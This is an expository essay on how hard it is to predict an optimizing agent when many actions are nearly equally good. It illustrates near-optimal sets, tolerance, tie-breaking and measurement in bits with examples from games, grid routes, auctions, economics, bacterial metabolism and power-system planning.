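# Predicting optimizers when many actions are nearly equally good

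## What it tells a predictor that an agent optimizes

An optimizer is an agent that chooses its actions to make some quantity as large or as small as it can. A chess program maximizes its estimate of how good its position is, a delivery firm minimizes its fuel bill, and economists often model shoppers and companies as optimizers too. Part of the assumption's appeal is that it seems to lead directly to predictions, since a predictor can work out which action is best and forecast that the agent will take it.

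That recipe needs a single best action, and often there isn't one. Two roads may take equally long, or many wordings of an email would do. A predictor who knows that the agent optimizes then knows how well it will perform, but may know almost nothing about which action it will choose. How uncertain the predictor remains depends mostly on how many options score at or near the top and on what makes the agent choose one of them.

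### The terms, on a drive to the airport

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) has a good example for explaining the vocabulary. A friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way the car will turn at any given junction, but you are confident that you'll arrive.

Suppose the motorway takes 30 minutes, the river road 31, the ring road 34 and the old town 50. The *objective* is the quantity the agent is trying to maximize or minimize, here the travel time. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet, so your friend's policy includes not only a route but also what to do if the motorway is closed. The *optimal set* contains every option that reaches the best score, here only the motorway. The *margin* is the difference between the best score and the second best, here one minute.

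But hardly anyone drives to the minute. Say your friend shrugs off a loss of up to five. Those five minutes are the *tolerance*, usually written ε, and the *near-optimal set* contains everything that falls short of the best by no more than that:

N(ε) = { a : U(a) ≥ U* − ε }

where U(a) is the score of option a and U* is the best available score. (For travel times, let the score be minus the number of minutes.) The old town is out and the other three routes are in.

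The motorway and the river road are a *near-tie*, since their scores differ by less than the tolerance. If roadworks added a minute to the motorway, the two would be a *tie*, with exactly equal scores. Whatever makes the car take one road rather than the other is the *tie-breaking rule*, whether or not anybody designed it. For example, the satnav may list the motorway first, or your friend may have taken the river road yesterday.

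If the margin between the best action and the next best is bigger than the agent's tolerance, only the best action is near-optimal, and you know the agent will take it. For example, a friend who cares about every half-minute will take the motorway.

### Score, features, action

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to check all this by hand. Suppose X opens in the top left corner, O replies in the centre, and X takes the top middle square. X now threatens to complete the top row. O has six empty squares to choose from, and five of them let X win on the next move. Anyone who knows that O plays perfectly can therefore predict that O will take the top right corner.

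Now change one thing. X's second move goes to the bottom right corner instead, diagonally opposite the first. O again has six empty squares. The two remaining corners lose against good play, because X can answer with a double threat. The four edge squares all hold the draw, and by symmetry there is nothing to separate them. A predictor who knows that O plays perfectly can say that O won't lose and that O will play on an edge. As for which edge, the predictor has a one-in-four guess. (On the empty board things are looser still, since all nine opening moves lead to a draw between perfect players.)

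A predictor might want to foresee an agent's score, some feature of its behavior, or its particular action. By definition, an optimal agent scores U* and a near-optimal one scores within ε of it, so a predictor who knows U* can predict the score without examining any of the options. A feature can be predicted if every member of the near-optimal set has it, as with "plays on an edge" above. Finding such a *shared feature* requires examining the set. The particular action can be predicted only when the set has a single member.

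When chance affects the result, the predictor knows only the agent's average score over the possible outcomes. For example, a predictor who knows that a gambler bets optimally knows the gambler's odds, but not whether the gambler will win.

*Belief in Intelligence* uses chess to show the contrast between score and action. A weak player tries to guess the next move of Garry Kasparov and of "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster. The weak player can only guess whatever looks best to a weak player, so the guess is the same for both. Yudkowsky argues that believing Kasparov is better means assigning more probability to final positions in which Kasparov wins. That seems right, and it makes the belief a prediction about the score.

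The drive, the chess game and the four edges involve somewhat different kinds of uncertainty. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, which uses the chess computer Deep Blue as its example, describes how an observer facing a sufficiently intelligent program becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of where they will lead. Much of that uncertainty comes from the observer's inability to work out the best move, so more computing power would reduce it. Uncertainty can also come from not knowing the circumstances. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay points out that if you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely but not when the heating will come on, because you don't know the weather. A weather forecast would help there, but neither a forecast nor computing power helps when actions are tied. Even an observer with unlimited computing power, who has solved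 noughts and crosses completely, can't say which edge O will play.

### Ten blocks east, ten blocks north

Knowing that an agent optimizes can still leave a predictor with many equally good actions to choose among. Suppose someone in a city on a regular grid wants to walk to a corner ten blocks east and ten blocks north by a shortest route. Every shortest route has 20 blocks, ten in each direction, so routes differ only in which ten of the 20 go east. MathWorld's *Lattice Path* gives the number of ways to arrange a steps east and b steps north as C(a+b, a), which here is C(20, 10) = 184,756.

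A predictor who knows only that the walker takes a shortest route therefore knows the route's length but has 184,756 candidates for the route itself. Identifying it would take log₂(184,756), or about 17.5, bits of information, equivalent to between 17 and 18 yes-or-no questions. If the walker might also make one two-block detour, there are roughly 15 million more possible walks.

The uncertainty reaches its maximum of 17.5 bits only if every route is equally likely. Other walkers can optimize the same objective equally well and be easier to predict. Suppose a walker flips a fair coin at each corner where both directions still lead closer. The route that runs due east and then due north now has a probability of 1 in 1,024 instead of 1 in 184,756, and the total uncertainty drops to about 16.5 bits. A walker who dislikes turning takes one of only two routes, east then north or north then east,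 which leaves at most one bit of uncertainty.

Features of the route fall in between. Some are certain, such as that no shortest route ever goes west or south. Others hold only for most shortest routes. On 82% of them, for example, the walker is four, five or six blocks east at the halfway point. Turning such a share into a probability requires an assumption about how the walker breaks ties, because a walker who dislikes turning is never in that range at halfway.

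Scientific American's *Encountering Combinatorics in the Wild* describes a real case. A mathematician's new walk to choir practice covers eight blocks in one direction and six at right angles to it. The C(14, 6) = 3,003 sensible routes are all about equally long, so she chooses based on growling dogs, safe places to cross and pretty front gardens.

Her full objective includes avoiding the dogs, so what looked like a tie may have a single best route. Learning more about what an agent wants is therefore a good way to shrink the set. But a predictor usually knows only something like the fact that she wants a short walk. Even a longer list of wants may not single out one route, since two streets can both be free of dogs.

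There are far more optimal policies than optimal routes. The ten-by-ten grid has 100 corners at which going east and going north are equally good, and a policy has to give a direction for each of them, including the ones the walker will never reach. Since any combination is optimal, there are 2¹⁰⁰ optimal policies, about 10³⁰, for only 184,756 routes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves more generally that optimal actions in different situations can be combined freely, so with A actions and S situations there can be up to A^S optimal policies. This also makes the set easy to describe, by listing the optimal actions at each corner. A predictor can therefore have a short, complete description of the agent's optimal policies without knowing which one the agent will follow.

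### Why theorists call ties harmless

Most of the theory of optimal behavior covers ties in a sentence or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the recommended option as one whose utility "equals or exceeds" that of every other, so several options can qualify. The standard result in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, is that any policy is optimal if it takes only actions with the highest expected total reward, in any proportion.

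*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's 2016 thesis, calls two actions with the same optimal value an "argmax tie" and states that how the agent breaks it "is irrelevant and can be arbitrary". *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), an earlier paper on the same kind of agent, also calls it irrelevant. Tie-breaking doesn't affect the agent's score, but it does matter to anyone who has to predict the action. The theorems don't mention this difference because they concern the score.

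The same thesis describes an extreme case, in which an environment has traps, states that an agent can enter but never recover from. Leike notes that once the agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad and therefore all optimal. You could predict that agent's future reward perfectly and still have no idea what it will do next.

Leike also shows that a tie can be hard to detect. AIXI is an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward across all computable environments, weighting simpler ones more heavily. It can easily choose between two tied actions, but establishing that they are tied is hard because estimates of their values can keep getting closer without any finite calculation showing that the values are equal. An agent that settles for an ε-optimal policy doesn't need to determine whether actions are exactly tied, and Leike proves that an ordinary program can approximate such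 an agent in the limit.

That tolerance makes the agent harder to predict. An exactly optimal policy takes optimal actions in every situation it can reach, but Leike points out that a policy within ε of the best at the outset may be further from it later. It can do badly in unlikely situations, since these barely affect the average.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) argues briefly that a tie-break must come from outside the objective. Suppose actions *a* and *b* tie, and a deterministic rule whose only input is the set of tied actions returns *a*. If the two names are swapped, the set is still {*a*, *b*}, so the rule still returns *a*, which now names the other action. The rule's choice therefore depends on how the actions are labeled.

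In practice, an optimizer's choice among equally good actions may depend on a detail as minor as the order of a loop. In a well-known exercise, a gambler tries to reach $100 by betting on a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. With $51, staking $1 and staking $49 are both optimal, and each gives about a 40.3% chance of reaching $100. Typical code for the exercise tries the stakes from smallest to largest and switches only when a new stake beats the current one by more than 10⁻⁸, so it settles on small stakes. Setting that threshold to zero or running the loop backwards gives a different policy with the same chances of success. Someone who knew only the objective could not predict whether the gambler would look cautious or reckless.

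Theorists who need a definite action usually stipulate one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) numbers all possible outcome distributions and picks the lowest-numbered one among those tied for best, then does the same for policies. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) assumes that the best action is almost surely unique, then adds a random draw for cases where it isn't unique. These stipulations are technical conveniences, and neither paper offers them as claims about how real agents behave.

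The assumption about how an agent breaks ties matters once someone else has a stake in what the agent does. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024) studies a principal who pays an agent to act on its behalf. The analysis has to either assume that an indifferent agent chooses the action the principal prefers or add a tiny bonus so that it does.

A predictor can have that kind of stake too. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick restates in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), an open box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box. It has left the closed box empty if it predicted that you would take both or, Nozick adds, that you would let some random event decide. You now take either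 the closed box alone (*one-boxing*) or both boxes (*two-boxing*).

This predictor has to decide whether to fill the box, so it needs to predict which act you will choose. Knowing that you want money and are good at getting it is not enough. If you judged the two acts exactly equally good, knowing that you optimize would not help it predict your choice.

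## Measuring how many options are nearly optimal

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has to distinguish only two acts, but most predictors face far more options. How hard prediction is depends on how many of these are good enough for the agent. To count them, a predictor has to decide how large a loss the agent would accept compared with the best option, then find every option within that limit.

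### Setting the tolerance

An agent may put up with a loss because it doesn't notice it. If your friend's estimates of travel time are off by two or three minutes either way, your friend can't reliably detect the one-minute difference between the motorway and the river road, and may take either. Estimates from data have the same problem. Suppose doctors have tried each of two drugs on 300 patients, and about 30% recovered on each. The difference between the two recovery rates then has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, so the doctors couldn't reliably detect a real difference of one or two points.

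An agent may also notice a loss and accept it because avoiding it isn't worth the effort. For example, it isn't worth spending three minutes on traffic reports to save one minute of driving. *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* (Chetty, 2009) limits how large such a loss can be. Suppose changing your working hours is a hassle you would pay $50 to avoid. You would never accept losing more than $100 in a year by working the wrong hours, because you could switch to the right ones and back again for $100. The loss you tolerate is therefore at most twice the cost of switching.

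The loss a person will tolerate also depends on the stakes. A friend who doesn't mind losing five minutes on a relaxed morning will mind when check-in is about to close. If the tolerance is a percentage, the total must be stated too. Chetty uses 1% as a benchmark, but notes that a fixed cost of changing behavior is 12 times larger as a share of a month's spending than of a year's.

A predictor rarely knows the tolerance, so it helps to work out the near-optimal set for several values. On the drive to the airport, the set contains one route if the tolerance is below one minute, two routes from one minute up to four, three from four minutes up to 20, and all four from 20 minutes. A predictor who can't tell whether your friend tolerates five minutes or fifteen gets the same three routes either way.

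### Why smooth choices leave so much room

When the agent chooses a quantity, such as how many hours to work, the near-optimal set is usually a range. It can be surprisingly wide. Take the objective

U(x) = 1 − (x − 1)²

The best choice is x = 1, with a score of 1, and any other x loses (x − 1)². An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01, or 1% of the best score, can choose any x from 0.9 to 1.1, since (x − 1)² ≤ 0.01 throughout that range. Its choice can therefore differ from the best one by up to 10% in either direction.

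The same thing happens near any smooth peak x* that lies inside the permitted range. The slope there is zero, so the first term that matters is the squared one:

U(x) ≈ U* − (c/2)(x − x*)²

where c measures how sharply the score curves downward at the peak. Requiring the loss to be at most ε gives

|x − x*| ≤ √(2ε/c)

Because of the square root, dividing the tolerance by 100 only divides the range by 10. So even an agent that comes very close to the best score can be hard to predict.

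This doesn't apply if the peak is a sharp point. With U(x) = 1 − |x − 1|, a 1% loss only allows x between 0.99 and 1.01. It also doesn't apply if a limit keeps the agent from reaching the peak. A driver who wants to go faster than the speed limit, but never breaks it, loses something with every mile per hour below it, so you can predict the driver's speed quite well.

### Flat peaks in economics

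The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued in 1985 that people and firms who fall slightly short of the best choice lose very little, but can have a much larger effect on the whole economy. Later work measured how little they lose.

One theory of consumption holds that people base their spending on their long-run income and keep it smooth when their income fluctuates. Cochrane (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption to Near-Rational Alternatives*, calculated how much people would lose by instead spending exactly what they earn each quarter. In the settings that popular tests of the theory assume, the loss is typically less than 10 cents to $1 per quarter. The theory therefore predicts smooth spending only for people who would make an effort to avoid such small losses. Cochrane proposed treating the range of choices with trivial losses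 as a model's "economic standard errors". A predictor could report this near-optimal set with any forecast that assumes optimization.

In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Subjects in experiments consistently bid more than the theory predicts for people who care only about their average winnings. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, similarly argued for measuring how much money subjects lost by overbidding instead of how far their bids were from the predicted ones, and concluded that the evidence was too weak to reject the theory.

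An example shows why the two measures can disagree. Suppose four bidders each have a private value for the item, drawn uniformly from $0 to $10. In theory, each should bid three quarters of that value. If your value is $5, you should bid $3.75, which gains you about 16 cents on average. Bidding 10% too much costs you about one cent. If your value is $9, the same mistake costs about 11 cents, because you are much more likely to win and pay the extra.

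That difference is central to *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (1992), a reply by Cox, Smith and Walker, whose experiments Harrison had criticized. They object that Harrison reports only median losses, and the median bidder hardly ever wins. In one series of their experiments, subjects earned an average of $22.48 per experiment, while the bids the theory predicts would have earned $48.42. Tripling the payoffs had no significant effect on bids. Multiplying them by as much as 20 also had no significant effect, and if anything the bids moved further from the prediction.

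The reply seems right about these auctions. If people overbid only because it cost them little, they should have stopped when it cost them more. Cox and colleagues suggest that bidders dislike risk, in which case the high bids were the best ones given what the bidders wanted. They also point out more generally that a strict maximizer would choose the best option however small its advantage. If an agent passes up small gains, it must care about something else too, such as effort.

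Chetty applied the square-root rule to taxes and work. If the optimal quantity of something falls 1% when its price rises 1%, a tolerance of 1% of spending lets the amount chosen vary by about 14% either way. For a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to have a job, the same tolerance lets the share of people saying yes vary by only about 1%. People who are nearly indifferent may choose either way, but there are few of them, and everyone else would lose more than the tolerance allows by choosing wrongly.

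This may explain why studies of tax changes kept finding that people with jobs barely adjusted their hours, although comparisons between countries suggested that taxes matter. Chetty calculated that ignoring the large US tax reform of 1986 cost everyone except top earners less than 2% of a year's income, and in the short run only top earners responded. Fifteen differing estimates are compatible with a single underlying response if people tolerate losses of 1% of their after-tax earnings. In that case, a 1% rise in take-home pay per hour would eventually raise hours by between 0.28% and 0.54%. The smallest tolerance that reconciles the estimates is 0.5%, which gives a response of 0.33%.

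Chetty also shows that large price changes are much more informative than small ones. Suppose we observe demand moving by 0.2% for every 1% change in price. If the price changed by 20%, the true long-run response could be more than ten times as strong, but if it changed by 40%, the true response could be at most about four times as strong. So a predictor can learn more about what an agent cares about by watching it when a lot is at stake.

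### How near-ties multiply

Most plans involve several decisions, and the number of nearly optimal plans multiplies with each one. Suppose a plan has eight steps with two options each, and picking the worse option at any step lowers the plan's value by 0.1% of the maximum. There are 2⁸ = 256 plans, and the worst is only 0.8% below the best. If the agent accepts any plan within 0.8% of the best and picks among them at random, a predictor who knows only which plans are acceptable has a 1 in 256 chance of naming the right one.

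Even with partial knowledge of the tie-breaking rule, a predictor will rarely get the whole plan right. Suppose the agent favors one option at each step and takes it 58% of the time, as chess engines do when choosing between equally evaluated moves. If the eight steps are independent, the most likely plan has a probability of 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, which is more than three times better than guessing. For the predictor to name the whole plan correctly half the time, the agent would have to take its favored option about 92% of the time at every step.

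The size of the set also depends heavily on the tolerance. Only nine of the 256 plans, the best one and the eight with a single slip, are within 0.1% of the best. At 0.2% there are 37, and at 0.4% there are 163. The number of near-optimal plans grows quickly with the number of steps. With 30 such steps there are about a billion plans, all within 3% of the best.

### Optimization in bits

Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes measuring how much an optimizer has achieved by the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it reached. The base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of this fraction gives the optimization in bits. For example, if one outcome in 1,024 is at least that good, the agent has exerted ten bits of optimization. The essay notes that the same idea applies to plans, using the fraction of possible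 plans that are as good as the agent's.

Applied to a set A of possible actions, this splits a predictor's uncertainty in two:

log₂|A| = log₂(|A| / |N(ε)|) + log₂|N(ε)|

The left side is the uncertainty of a predictor who knows nothing. The first term on the right is how much that uncertainty falls when the predictor learns that the agent's action is in the near-optimal set, and the second is the uncertainty that remains.

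The walker on the grid, choosing among four directions for each of 20 blocks, has 4²⁰ possible walks, about a trillion, or 40 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that the walker takes one of the 184,756 shortest routes removes 22.5 bits and leaves the same 17.5 as before.

An agent can be a powerful optimizer by this measure and still be unpredictable. If it picks the single best of a million options, it exerts about 20 bits of optimization and leaves no uncertainty about its choice. If it picks any of the best million out of a trillion options, it also exerts about 20 bits, but leaves about 20 bits of uncertainty about which one it chose.

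The remaining uncertainty also depends on how much detail the predictor wants. If the predictor also asks which of two pavements the walker uses on each block, and the walker doesn't care which, the total uncertainty rises by 20 bits. Knowing that the walker chooses optimally still removes only 22.5 bits, so all of the extra 20 bits remain.

Counting options treats them all as equally likely, which is often unrealistic. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, instead assumes a default distribution, which can describe what would happen if the agent did nothing. When the starting probabilities are unequal, only if the default matches what the predictor already expected does learning that the agent optimizes remove log₂(1/p) bits of uncertainty on average, where p is the default probability of the near-optimal set. A predictor who already expected a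 good result learns less from hearing that the agent optimizes.

Bits are also a natural unit for grading forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave probability q to what actually happened receives a penalty of log₂(1/q) bits. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the agent will take one of n near-optimal actions. However the forecaster spreads its probability, at least one of these actions gets no more than 1/n, and the agent might take that one. The lowest penalty the forecaster can guarantee is therefore log₂ n, and it can guarantee this only by giving each action probability 1/n.

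A forecaster who knows how often the agent takes each option can do better. If option a has probability p(a), the lowest possible average penalty is the entropy of the tie-breaking rule:

H = Σ p(a) log₂(1/p(a))

For the 256 plans, the penalty is 8 bits for a forecaster who knows only the set. Knowing about the 58% lean lowers it to 7.85 bits. It falls to zero only if the agent follows a fixed rule and the forecaster knows both the rule and everything the rule depends on. An overconfident forecaster who gets the direction of the lean right but puts it at 90% has an average penalty of 11.9 bits, considerably more than the 8 bits from spreading probability evenly.

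### Computing the near-optimal actions

A predictor can't list every plan when there are billions, so it needs a more compact description. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, developed one for software that advises doctors. Their policy gives the doctor a set of actions to choose from in each situation, rather than the single action an ordinary policy gives. The set-valued policy is ε-optimal if, starting from any situation, even the worst permitted choices lead to an expected result at least 1 − ε times the best possible.

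To check a candidate policy, the method computes the outcome if an adversary always chose the worst permitted action. This is an ordinary planning problem with the signs of the rewards reversed. The search starts from actions that would be safe even if everything afterward fell short by the full tolerance. It then adds one action at a time, checking the policy after each addition. Adding an action can never improve the worst case, so once a policy fails, the search can skip every larger policy that contains it.

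Milani Fard and Pineau tested this on a clinical trial of depression treatments with more than 4,000 patients. Patients went through up to four steps of treatment, there were 19 treatments in all, and the objective was the chance of remission. For the second step, the number of recommended treatments grew with the tolerance as follows:

| Depression score | ε = 0 | ε = 1% | ε = 1.5% | ε = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
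| Below 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 to below 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 to below 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 to 27 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ways to treat all four groups | 1 | 2 | 16 | 48 |

For the patients with the mildest symptoms, the best treatment was cognitive therapy. At a tolerance of 2%, two single drugs and a combination of two other drugs also counted as nearly optimal. With that tolerance, a doctor could pick any of 48 rules for this step and lose at most 2% of the best chance of remission. If that chance is 50%, the loss is at most one percentage point.

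These figures treat the trial's estimates as exact, but the uncertainty in those estimates could easily be larger than 2%. The table may therefore undercount the treatments that doctors have no good reason to rank.

The method was built to give advice, and it can mislead someone who uses it for prediction. An agent can't combine nearly optimal actions as freely as exactly optimal ones, because their losses add up. Suppose a plan has two steps, a slip at either lowers its value by 3%, and the tolerance is 5%. The agent can slip at either step but not both, so three of the four possible plans are near-optimal. Any set-valued policy that allows all three also allows the fourth, so the largest one that stays within the tolerance covers only two plans. A predictor who relied on it would rule out a plan the agent may well follow.

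A near-tie in the predictor's model may also be a clear choice for the agent. Milani Fard and Pineau had people click through Wikipedia pages in search of a target word, and highlighted words that their model rated within 10% of the best. For the target "marriage", people with these hints found the word 2.63 times on average, compared with 1.94 without hints and 1.88 for the computer alone. The hints made a significant difference for three of the four targets. People apparently had knowledge about the suggested words that the model lacked, so words with nearly equal ratings weren't equally good to them.

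### Are ties too rare to matter?

One could object that exact ties almost never happen. If scores vary continuously and nothing forces two of them to match, the probability of an exact tie is zero. Some theorists rely on this when they assume that the best action is unique.

The argument is correct, but it only shows that the margin is above zero. With many options, the margin is often tiny. If a thousand options have scores drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the best beats the second best by about 0.001 on average, and about ten others are within 0.01 of it. Milani Fard and Pineau generated small decision problems with random rewards, where exact ties have probability zero. The one they display has five situations with four actions each, and tolerances of 1% to 3% are enough to allow several actions per situation.

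A unique best action helps a predictor only if the predictor can identify it, which requires knowing the scores more precisely than the margin between the best action and the second best. If the margin is 0.001 and the predictor's estimates are off by 0.01, the predictor does about as badly as it would with an exact tie, even if the agent always picks the best action.

Besides, many real objectives don't behave like random numbers. The four edges in noughts and crosses tie by symmetry, and the walker's shortest routes tie by definition. Ties also arise when an objective has only a few possible values, such as win, draw and loss, or when it doesn't depend on a detail, such as which pavement you use. Adding a tiny random bonus to each option would break all these ties, but the new objective would describe a different agent, one that cares about things the original doesn't.

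### Do more capable agents have fewer options?

Greater capability can shrink the near-optimal set, because a more capable agent notices smaller differences. If the agent with the eight-step plan lowers its tolerance from 0.8% to 0.1%, the number of near-optimal plans falls from 256 to nine. But a more capable agent may also see more options. If it divides the same task into 16 steps, and each slip loses half as much value as before, 137 plans are within 0.1% of the best.

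The balance depends partly on how good the new options are. When scores spread evenly up to a ceiling, the number of near-optimal options is roughly proportional to the number of options times the tolerance. An agent that finds ten times as many options and cuts its tolerance to a tenth therefore has about as many near-optimal options as before. When scores follow a power law, as the returns on startup investments roughly do, the typical percentage gap between the best and the second best is the same for a million options as for a thousand, so searching more widely doesn't put more options near the top. A single discovery can also remove all the earlier options from the near-optimal set. If your friend finds a 20-minute road to the airport, the motorway, the river road and the ring road all drop out.

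Getting better at telling options apart does not break an exact tie, unless someone adds a rule that favors one of the tied options. Leike proves that Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly draws a random guess about its environment and acts on it, eventually does as well as the best policy in a broad class of environments. That guarantee is about the value of the agent's policy, so the agent can keep switching between tied actions forever.

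Learning more sometimes creates ties between options. A beginner at noughts and crosses may believe that the center is the only good opening and play it every time. A perfect player facing another perfect player knows that all nine openings are equally good, so their opening is harder to predict.

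## Finding what all near-optimal solutions have in common

O's four good replies in noughts and crosses were few enough to check by eye for a shared feature. When there are billions of near-optimal options, or a continuous range of them, a predictor has to find what they share without checking each one.

### The smallest and largest value of a feature

Pick a feature of the agent's behavior that you can write as a number f(a), such as how much fuel a driver uses. Then find its smallest and largest values in the near-optimal set:

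f_min = min f(a) and f_max = max f(a), over all a with U(a) ≥ U* − ε

You can find the range of a feature across all near-optimal solutions with three optimizations. The first finds the best score, U*. The other two minimize and maximize the feature while keeping the score within ε of U*. If the minimum and maximum are close together, you can predict the feature for any agent that stays within the tolerance, however it breaks ties. If they are far apart, you can infer little about the feature from knowing that the agent optimizes.

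Suppose a power company has to supply 100 units of electricity as cheaply as it can. It has four plants, each with a capacity of 60 units. Plant A costs 10 per unit, B costs 10.1, C costs 10.2 and D costs 20. The cheapest plan runs A at 60 and B at 40, for a total of 1,004. The output of each plant can range as follows, depending on how much extra cost (or *slack*) the company accepts:

| Slack | A | B | C | D |
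|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 50–60 | 30–50 | 0–10 | 0–0.1 |
| 0.5% | 25–60 | 0–60 | 0–45 | 0–0.5 |
| 1% | 0–60 | 0–60 | 0–60 | 0–1 |
| 5% | 0–60 | 0–60 | 0–60 | 0–5 |

At 1% slack, a predictor knows the cost to within 1% and knows that D supplies at most about one unit, because every unit that D produces instead of B adds 9.9 to the cost. But the predictor knows nothing about the output of A, the cheapest plant, beyond its capacity. A could be running at full capacity or not at all, since meeting demand without it, with B at 60 and C at 40, costs 1,014, just within the limit of 1,014.04.

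The ranges for single plants don't show the limits on combinations of plants. Any one of A, B and C can be off at 1% slack, but no two of them can be off at once, because the remaining plants couldn't cover demand within the budget. Any two of them together supply at least about 39 units. You find this only if you treat a sum such as A + B as a feature and minimize it. The procedure doesn't determine which features to try, so a predictor can overlook a perfectly reliable one.

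Some methods map the whole near-optimal set for a handful of features at once. In *G-ORACLE*, Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026) start from the smallest and largest value of each feature. They then build an inner shape from solutions they have already found and an outer shape that must contain all the others, and refine both until the gap between them is as small as the user wants. They note that minimizing and maximizing features alone doesn't measure how much of the set remains unexplored.

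### Yes-or-no features

For a feature that is either present or absent, the predictor checks whether any near-optimal solution has it and whether any lacks it. If only one kind of solution exists, the predictor knows whether the agent's choice will have the feature.

Logicians use the same test on formulas, where every solution counts as equally good. They call the variables that take the same value in every solution the formula's *backbone*. *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (2013) explains that you can find the backbone by using a solver to check, for each variable, whether the formula has a solution with that variable true and whether it has one with that variable false.

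*A Comparative Analysis of Backbone Algorithms for Configurable Software Systems* (Cambelo, Heradio and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with seven variables, *a* to *g*. The formula requires that *a* is false, that *a* or *c* is true, and that *c* implies *d*, so *c* and *d* must be true. It also requires that *a* implies *b*, that *c* implies *e* or *f*, and that *g* implies *f*. Ten solutions satisfy the formula, and *a*, *c* and *d* are the only variables that have the same value in all of them.

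In practice, the backbone is useful for software with thousands of optional components, where a formula describes which combinations work. The Linux kernel, for example, had 4,766 components that no valid configuration could include. Knowing the backbone also helps with counting solutions. For one system with 67,546 variables, a program that converts formulas into a countable form stopped without finishing after nearly two and a half hours. After Cambelo and colleagues used the backbone to simplify the formula, the program finished in 63 seconds.

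A formula can lack a backbone and still constrain its solutions. *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) gives the example "*x₁* or *x₂* or *x₃*". Seven of the eight possible assignments satisfy it. No variable has the same value in all seven, but each assignment makes at least one variable true, much as at least two of the three cheap plants must run.

### What a fast-growing bacterium has to do

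Biologists call this procedure *flux variability analysis*. Their models list the chemical reactions in a cell and assume the cell makes each substance as fast as it uses it. Many combinations of reaction rates, or fluxes, satisfy this, so biologists often also assume that a bacterium grows as fast as it can.

Mahadevan and Schilling (2003), in *The effects of alternate optimal solutions in constraint-based genome-scale metabolic models*, pointed out that even this usually doesn't determine the rates, because a cell can often turn the same inputs into the same products by several routes. They calculated how much the rates could vary in the gut bacterium *E. coli* when it lives on glucose, lactate or acetate.

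Some rates vary much less than others. *Escher-FBA*, which describes a web tool for such models, gives the ranges of two rates in a small *E. coli* model growing at almost its maximum rate. One step in the breakdown of sugar must run at between 15.44 and 16.68 units, so a predictor can estimate its rate to within about 4%. A step in a side route, the glyoxylate shunt, can run at anything from 0 to 2.64 units, so knowing that the cell grows at almost its maximum rate isn't enough to predict whether it uses this step.

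*Genome-Scale In Silico Models of E. coli Have Multiple Equivalent Phenotypic States* (Reed and Palsson, 2004) studied a larger model with 931 internal reactions under 136 growth conditions. On average, 49 reactions could vary without slowing growth. But under all but two of the conditions, the cell took in and gave off the same things in every optimal solution. So if we know that the cell grows optimally, we can predict what it takes in and gives off much better than what happens inside it. Mahadevan and Schilling note that experiments had confirmed the models' predictions of growth and by-products, which are largely predictable in this way.

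Reed and Palsson also found 201 reactions that every optimal solution used under every condition. They compared these with an experiment that had identified genes *E. coli* can't live without in a nutrient-rich medium, and only 81 of the reactions depended on such genes. This comparison is a weak test, because 20 of the other reactions had backup enzymes, 20 had no known gene, and for the remaining 80 the rich medium may have supplied what the cell would otherwise have had to make.

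Two rates can also vary, but only together. Reed and Palsson found 66 groups of reactions that optimal solutions always use together, and reasoned that a cell that regulates itself for growth should switch the genes in a group on and off together. Known regulation fitted this prediction for 45 of the groups, but measured gene activity was significantly correlated in only 18.

The claim that a cell never uses some reaction can easily fail when growth is slightly below its maximum. With oxygen available, 147 reactions appear in no optimal solution but become possible once growth may fall 1% below the maximum. Letting growth fall by 75% adds no further reactions. This happens because a cell can run almost any reaction at a very low rate with very little loss of growth. The power company's plant D is similar. At any slack above zero, a predictor can't conclude that D is off, but can conclude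 that it supplies less than two units as long as the slack is below about 2%. Predicting that something stays small is therefore safer than predicting that it doesn't happen at all.

### Power systems that cost almost the same

Energy planners use models like the four-plant example, but these can cover whole continents. In *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, Neumann and Brown (2019) modeled a European electricity system with 100 regions over a year in two-hour steps. The cheapest fully renewable system cost €246 billion a year and got about 80% of its electricity from wind. They then minimized and maximized the capacity of each technology at eight levels of slack from 0.5% to 10%.

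| Part of the cheapest system | Slack needed to do without it |
|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 4% |
| Offshore wind | 7.5% |
| Solar | 10% |
| Wind of either kind | More than 10% |
| Hydrogen storage | More than 10% |
| Some new transmission capacity | More than 10% |

Again, a combined feature is more reliable than its parts. At 10% slack, the system can do without either onshore or offshore wind, but it still needs more than 500 gigawatts of wind in total, about two thirds of the amount in the cheapest system. Even at 0.5% slack, onshore capacity can vary by around 200 gigawatts in either direction and offshore capacity by around 150, but the total varies by only about 100 because each can replace the other.

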